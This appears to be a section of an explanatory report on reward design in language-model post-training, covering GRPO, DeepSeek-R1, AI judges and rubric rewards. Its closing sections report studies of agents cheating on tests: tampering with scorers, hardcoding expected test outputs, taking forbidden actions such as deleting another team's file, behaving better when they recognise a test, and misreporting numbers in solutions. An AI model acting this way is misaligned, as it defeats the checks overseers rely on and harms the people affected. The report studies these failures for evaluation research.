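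Heavy optimisation produces visible faults. When Black and colleagues used an AI model to reward pictures for showing the requested number of animals, the generator learned to draw text resembling the number. Rewards learned from people can also fail. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, trained an image generator on a reward model fitted to users' choices. Without a KL penalty, its images converged on a single style, and different random starting points gave nearly identical pictures. Adding the penalty largely prevented this.

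People rating generated videos must judge motion as well as individual images. A reward model that scores frames separately can't distinguish smooth movement from a series of attractive but unrelated pictures, and a generator might score well by producing videos that barely move. In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025), Liu, Liu and colleagues collected separate human judgements of visual quality, motion and fit to the prompt. A developer who combines these into one reward still has to decide how to weigh motion against sharpness.

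## Whether tests, rubrics and AI judges replace human comparisons

Much of the reward in post-training now comes from programs that check answers, AI models that compare them, and graders that score them against a list of criteria. With these methods, people need to make far fewer comparisons, but they still choose the problems, write the principles and criteria, and check the results. Models can game a test or an AI judge, much as they exploit a reward model.

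### One training step on a maths problem

Developers often pair verifiable rewards with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs no value model. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train a reasoning model. The policy writes a group of answers to each problem, and the advantage of answer i is

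Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group).

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a maths problem. A program compares each final number with the known answer and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Two answers match, so

mean = 2/8 = 0.25;

standard deviation = √((2 · 0.75² + 6 · 0.25²)/8) = 0.433;

advantage of a correct answer = (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73;

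advantage of a wrong answer = (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

Training then makes the two correct answers more probable and the six wrong ones less probable, with each answer's update proportional to its advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's clip and the KL penalty. DeepSeek also rewarded answers for separating the reasoning from the final answer in a set format. If all eight answers follow the format, their rewards rise equally and their advantages don't change.

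A correct answer counts for more when it is rare. If only one of the eight were correct, its advantage would be 2.65. If all eight were correct, or all wrong, the model would have no differences to learn from. Guo and colleagues sampled 16 answers per problem, but a model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts will get all 16 wrong about 85 percent of the time. GRPO therefore needs problems that the model can already solve occasionally, so it depends on pretraining as much as RLHF does.

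### DeepSeek-R1

Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, traces the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", meaning RL on checkable answers, to Tülu 3, a 2024 model he helped build. He credits the later DeepSeek-R1 with popularising the method.

Guo and colleagues first trained a version called R1-Zero directly from a pretrained model, without supervised fine-tuning. Over 10,400 steps, programs graded about 5.3 million answers to problems in mathematics, coding and logic. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7 percent, well above the average human competitor's score. As training went on, the model reasoned at greater length and more often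 checked its work and tried other approaches.

Training constrained the policy only weakly. The KL penalty's coefficient, β, was 0.001, and every 400 steps the researchers replaced the reference model with the current policy, so the penalty never kept the policy close to its starting point for long. They avoided learned reward models for reasoning problems because they had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale RL.

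R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, and the model did poorly at writing and general questions. The researchers therefore alternated supervised fine-tuning with RL to train the full model, DeepSeek-R1. One new reward was the share of words in the intended language. This reward slightly lowered performance, but the researchers kept it because people find text in one language easier to read, a preference they wrote into training as a formula without collecting any comparisons.

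The final RL stage lasted 1,700 steps and added rewards from a learned preference model only in the last 400, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward without doing what the developer wanted. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, suggests that preference rewards were feasible only because earlier stages had already made the model's reasoning solid. The scores below show what the last stage changed:

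| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Before the last RL stage | Final DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 53.6 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The large gains were on open-ended requests, where there is no answer to check. It is unclear how much the preference rewards contributed to them, because the same stage also used rule-based rewards. AI models judge both open-ended benchmarks, and the preference model was trained on AI judgements collected with Arena-Hard's prompt format. Some of the improvement on Arena-Hard may therefore come from learning to write answers that AI judges of that kind rate highly.

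### AI judges in place of raters

Anthropic published the best-known early method for replacing human raters with a model in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). People wrote a short list of principles about avoiding harm. In the first stage, a model answered harmful requests, criticised its answers against a principle and rewrote them. Anthropic then trained the model on the rewritten answers using supervised fine-tuning.

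In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each request, and a model judged which was better according to one of the principles. The probabilities it assigned to the two answers became the training label for the reward model. If it gave the first answer 80 percent, for example, the reward model learned to predict 80 percent. RL then proceeded as in RLHF. The method replaced human raters only for harmlessness, since human comparisons still supplied the labels for helpfulness.

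*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. It also found that AI judges can favour an answer because of its position, because it is long, or because they wrote it.

Average agreement can hide large differences on particular features. In the 2025 experiments by Bharadwaj and colleagues, for example, the commercial chatbots favored flattery much more strongly than people did. An AI judge can therefore agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still push a policy toward behavior people wouldn't choose.

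To build its helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judge each pair of answers four times, choosing the order at random each time. DeepSeek averaged the four judgements, dropped pairs with close scores and made sure that preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall, which left 66,000 pairs. Random order removes position bias only on average, since about one pair in eight gets the same order in all four judgements. Judging each pair twice in each order would balance the order exactly. Neither procedure removes a bias toward flattering answers, which doesn't depend on the order.

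Training on these pairs is not RLHF by this report's definition, because no person compared the answers. Human judgement still influences the training indirectly, since the judge learned from human writing and, usually, from earlier human feedback. If the judge picked up a bias from that feedback, it can apply the same bias to many thousands of new pairs.

### Scoring an answer against a list of criteria

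A rubric divides the question of whether an answer is good into smaller ones. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, used rubrics to train a research agent that searches the web and writes long reports with citations. An AI judge gives each criterion a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the score is

(sum of weight × mark over all criteria) / (sum of the positive weights).

Suppose a user asks whether a drug prevents migraine. The rubric gives 3 points for reporting the largest trial, 2 for naming the main side effects and 1 for explaining how certain the evidence is, and subtracts 2 for copying long passages. An answer reports the trial and names half the main side effects, but doesn't explain how certain the evidence is and copies long passages from its sources. Its score is (3 + 1 + 0 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Without the copying, it would be 0.67.

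An overall preference would record none of these reasons. But whoever writes a rubric has to anticipate what matters, and a long report can be wrong in ways that no criterion covers. Shao and colleagues therefore revise the criteria during training. Before training, a program searches the web for each question, and a language model uses the results to write initial criteria, which stay in place throughout. At each step, the model reads several of the policy's current answers and adds criteria for strengths or faults that the existing ones don't cover. For example, if the policy starts copying its sources word for word, which makes its citations look accurate, a new criterion can penalise the copying.

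The program then discards added criteria on which all the answers get the same mark, and keeps a limited number of those on which marks vary most. This suits GRPO, which learns only from differences within a group. But the program can also discard an important added criterion because every answer fails it.

The agent has 8 billion parameters. It first learned by imitating about 16,000 examples of research written by GPT-5, then trained with RL on about 9,000 questions. Its average score on four benchmarks of long answers rose from 53.9 before RL to 65.6 after it:

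| Benchmark | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific literature | 72.3 | 88.3 |
| Health questions | 38.1 | 52.8 |
| Research questions | 68.5 | 75.7 |
| General research reports | 39.0 | 45.4 |

OpenAI's Deep Research, a commercial agent, averaged 64.9, although some of its scores came from samples of 100 questions. The best earlier open agent averaged 50.0. That comparison somewhat favours the new agent, because citations earn points on the scientific benchmark and earlier open agents gave none.

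Rubrics seem to work better when their criteria are based on evidence. In a shorter experiment without evolving rubrics, RL with one general instruction for every question barely changed the average score, from 54.7 to 54.8. Criteria written without a web search raised it to 55.6, and criteria written after a search raised it to 56.7. In another experiment, letting the rubrics evolve added as much as 2 points, and the advantage grew as training continued.

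The improvement did not depend on a stronger model as the judge. In the main run, versions of GPT-4.1 wrote and applied the rubrics, and the average after 1,000 steps was 59.6. When Shao and colleagues instead used the small model from which the agent had started, the average was 58.3. This fits the idea that judging is easier than writing, especially when the model writing the rubric can read search results and compare several answers. However, the agent had already learned a great deal from the GPT-5 examples.

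ICML's *Oral 3B Reinforcement Learning* session listed the paper under "RLHF and Post-training", although its reward uses no human comparisons. Experts still wrote or checked the rubrics in all four evaluation benchmarks, and medical experts helped write 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants. The agent was competitive with larger commercial systems at supporting its claims, but it recovered fewer of the expected facts than systems based on GPT-5 and Gemini. Rubric training may improve the form of a report more than its conclusions, although the other systems also had stronger underlying models.

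### What current post-training combines

No single reward covers everything a developer wants from a model, so recent recipes combine several:

| | Checked by a program | Judged by a model | Supplied by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1** | Final answers, code tests, format, language | Helpfulness and safety | Problems, safety guidelines, checks on training data |
| **DR Tulu** | Format and use of search | Rubric criteria and citations | Most of the questions, and the evaluation rubrics |

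The boundary between checks and judgements is not always clear. DeepSeek's longer report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains that for some problems, a simple program couldn't compare the model's answer with the reference answer. DeepSeek-V3 judged whether the two matched, and the researchers used the accepted solutions for supervised fine-tuning. For general requests, human annotators checked model-written examples for accuracy. DeepSeek thus used people more to correct training data than to choose between answers.

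Amazon's Rufus-Air recipe also combined several rewards but used no new human labels. OpenAI, by contrast, added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the other rewards for its faulty GPT-4o update.

In March 2026, Lambert described a general trend toward more computing at every stage of post-training, with a growing share going to verifiable rewards. Olmo 3.1, an open model with 32 billion parameters, was trained with RL for about 28 days on 224 processors, or roughly 150,000 processor-hours, and its performance was still rising when training stopped. Developers are also training agents that use tools over many steps.

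Lambert says that human preferences remain but are changing more slowly and get less attention. He adds that much of the data once collected from people now comes from AI. He gives chat style as the typical use of RLHF and mathematical reasoning as the typical use of verifiable rewards. Human comparisons still suit judgments about tone, helpfulness and which of two acceptable answers is better. They are also needed to check whether an AI judge still agrees with people, since another AI judge may share its errors.

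### Whether checkable rewards are more reliable

In his slides, Lambert describes verifiable rewards as "exact", with no proxy objective. DeepSeek's experience supports a weaker version of this claim. Its policy could keep improving through more than 10,000 steps of training on checked answers, while the researchers limited preference rewards to 400 steps. A program that checks answers won't accept 17 when the correct answer is 18, but a policy may find an answer that a reward model badly overrates.

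But a checking program is exact only about what it checks. A correct final number doesn't prove that the reasoning was sound, and passing a set of unit tests doesn't prove that a program works on other inputs. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for writing programs that passed two simple tests, training mainly made its wrong programs more convincing. The tests were a proxy for correctness, just as a reward model is a proxy for people's preferences.

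Mistakes in a check also do more damage on hard problems. Suppose a check accepts every correct answer and 5 percent of wrong ones. If the policy solves a problem half the time, about 5 percent of the accepted answers are wrong. If it solves the problem 1 percent of the time, about 83 percent are wrong, so training mostly reinforces wrong answers.

GRPO can make this worse, because it gives rare successes the largest advantages. If seven legitimate attempts at a programming problem fail and one answer passes by storing the expected test results, that answer gets an advantage of 2.65. More varied tests, or tests hidden from the policy, make such shortcuts harder to find. A formal proof checker allows far fewer of them, although someone still has to state the right theorem.

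Checkable rewards are therefore more reliable when the check covers nearly everything the developer cares about, as it does for many maths problems. Nobody can write such a check for most reports, conversations or advice. Using a rubric instead again requires a judge, which makes its own errors. Shao and colleagues found that a higher reward during training did not necessarily mean a higher score on their benchmarks. Silver and Sutton's grounded rewards would measure effects in the world, but those measurements can also miss part of the goal.

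### Agents that cheat on tests

Recent models also cheat on tests after training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before seeing other agents' work. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated. Review by an AI model offered limited protection, as 34 percent still cheated after the reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat.

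Cheating also carried over to new tasks. When given a new problem with no shared work to copy, 70 percent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. The agents were responding to what they read, and the experiments involved no RL. The results therefore show that a test can fail as a safeguard when agents share their work, but they don't show that training on tests caused the tendency to cheat.

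Government evaluators have found the same problem. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counted a model as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope of a test or took a forbidden action. It did not prompt any model to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, every model in AISI's cybersecurity tests did so. One model raised concerns about forbidden actions but carried them out anyway. AISI used an AI monitor to search the records, so its counts are lower bounds. In the United States, NIST, the federal standards agency, found agents solving test tasks with information they were not supposed to have. It used people to confirm each successful case, so automated graders have not replaced people in this task either.

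In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public comparison of models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. It includes 20 models, and the rates range from 0.8 to 62.8 percent of runs. These are some of them, including figures from Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*:

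| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with a scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using. The estimated cheating rates are considerably uncertain. For example, the rate for Claude Opus 5.5 is 4.1 percent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

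The tracker does not attribute the differences to a training method. A low rate could come from better tests during training, human feedback, AI feedback, or something else. Two Google models have very different rates, so a high rate is not inevitable for a company's models.

A low cheating rate may also partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the effect of adding a line to an environment designed to tempt agents, saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The author calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative. In the author's wider benchmark, AI graders marked some Fable 5.2 runs as cheating. To a person skimming the records, this first looked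 like a grading error, but a closer reading showed that the graders were right and the model had misreported the numbers used in its solutions.
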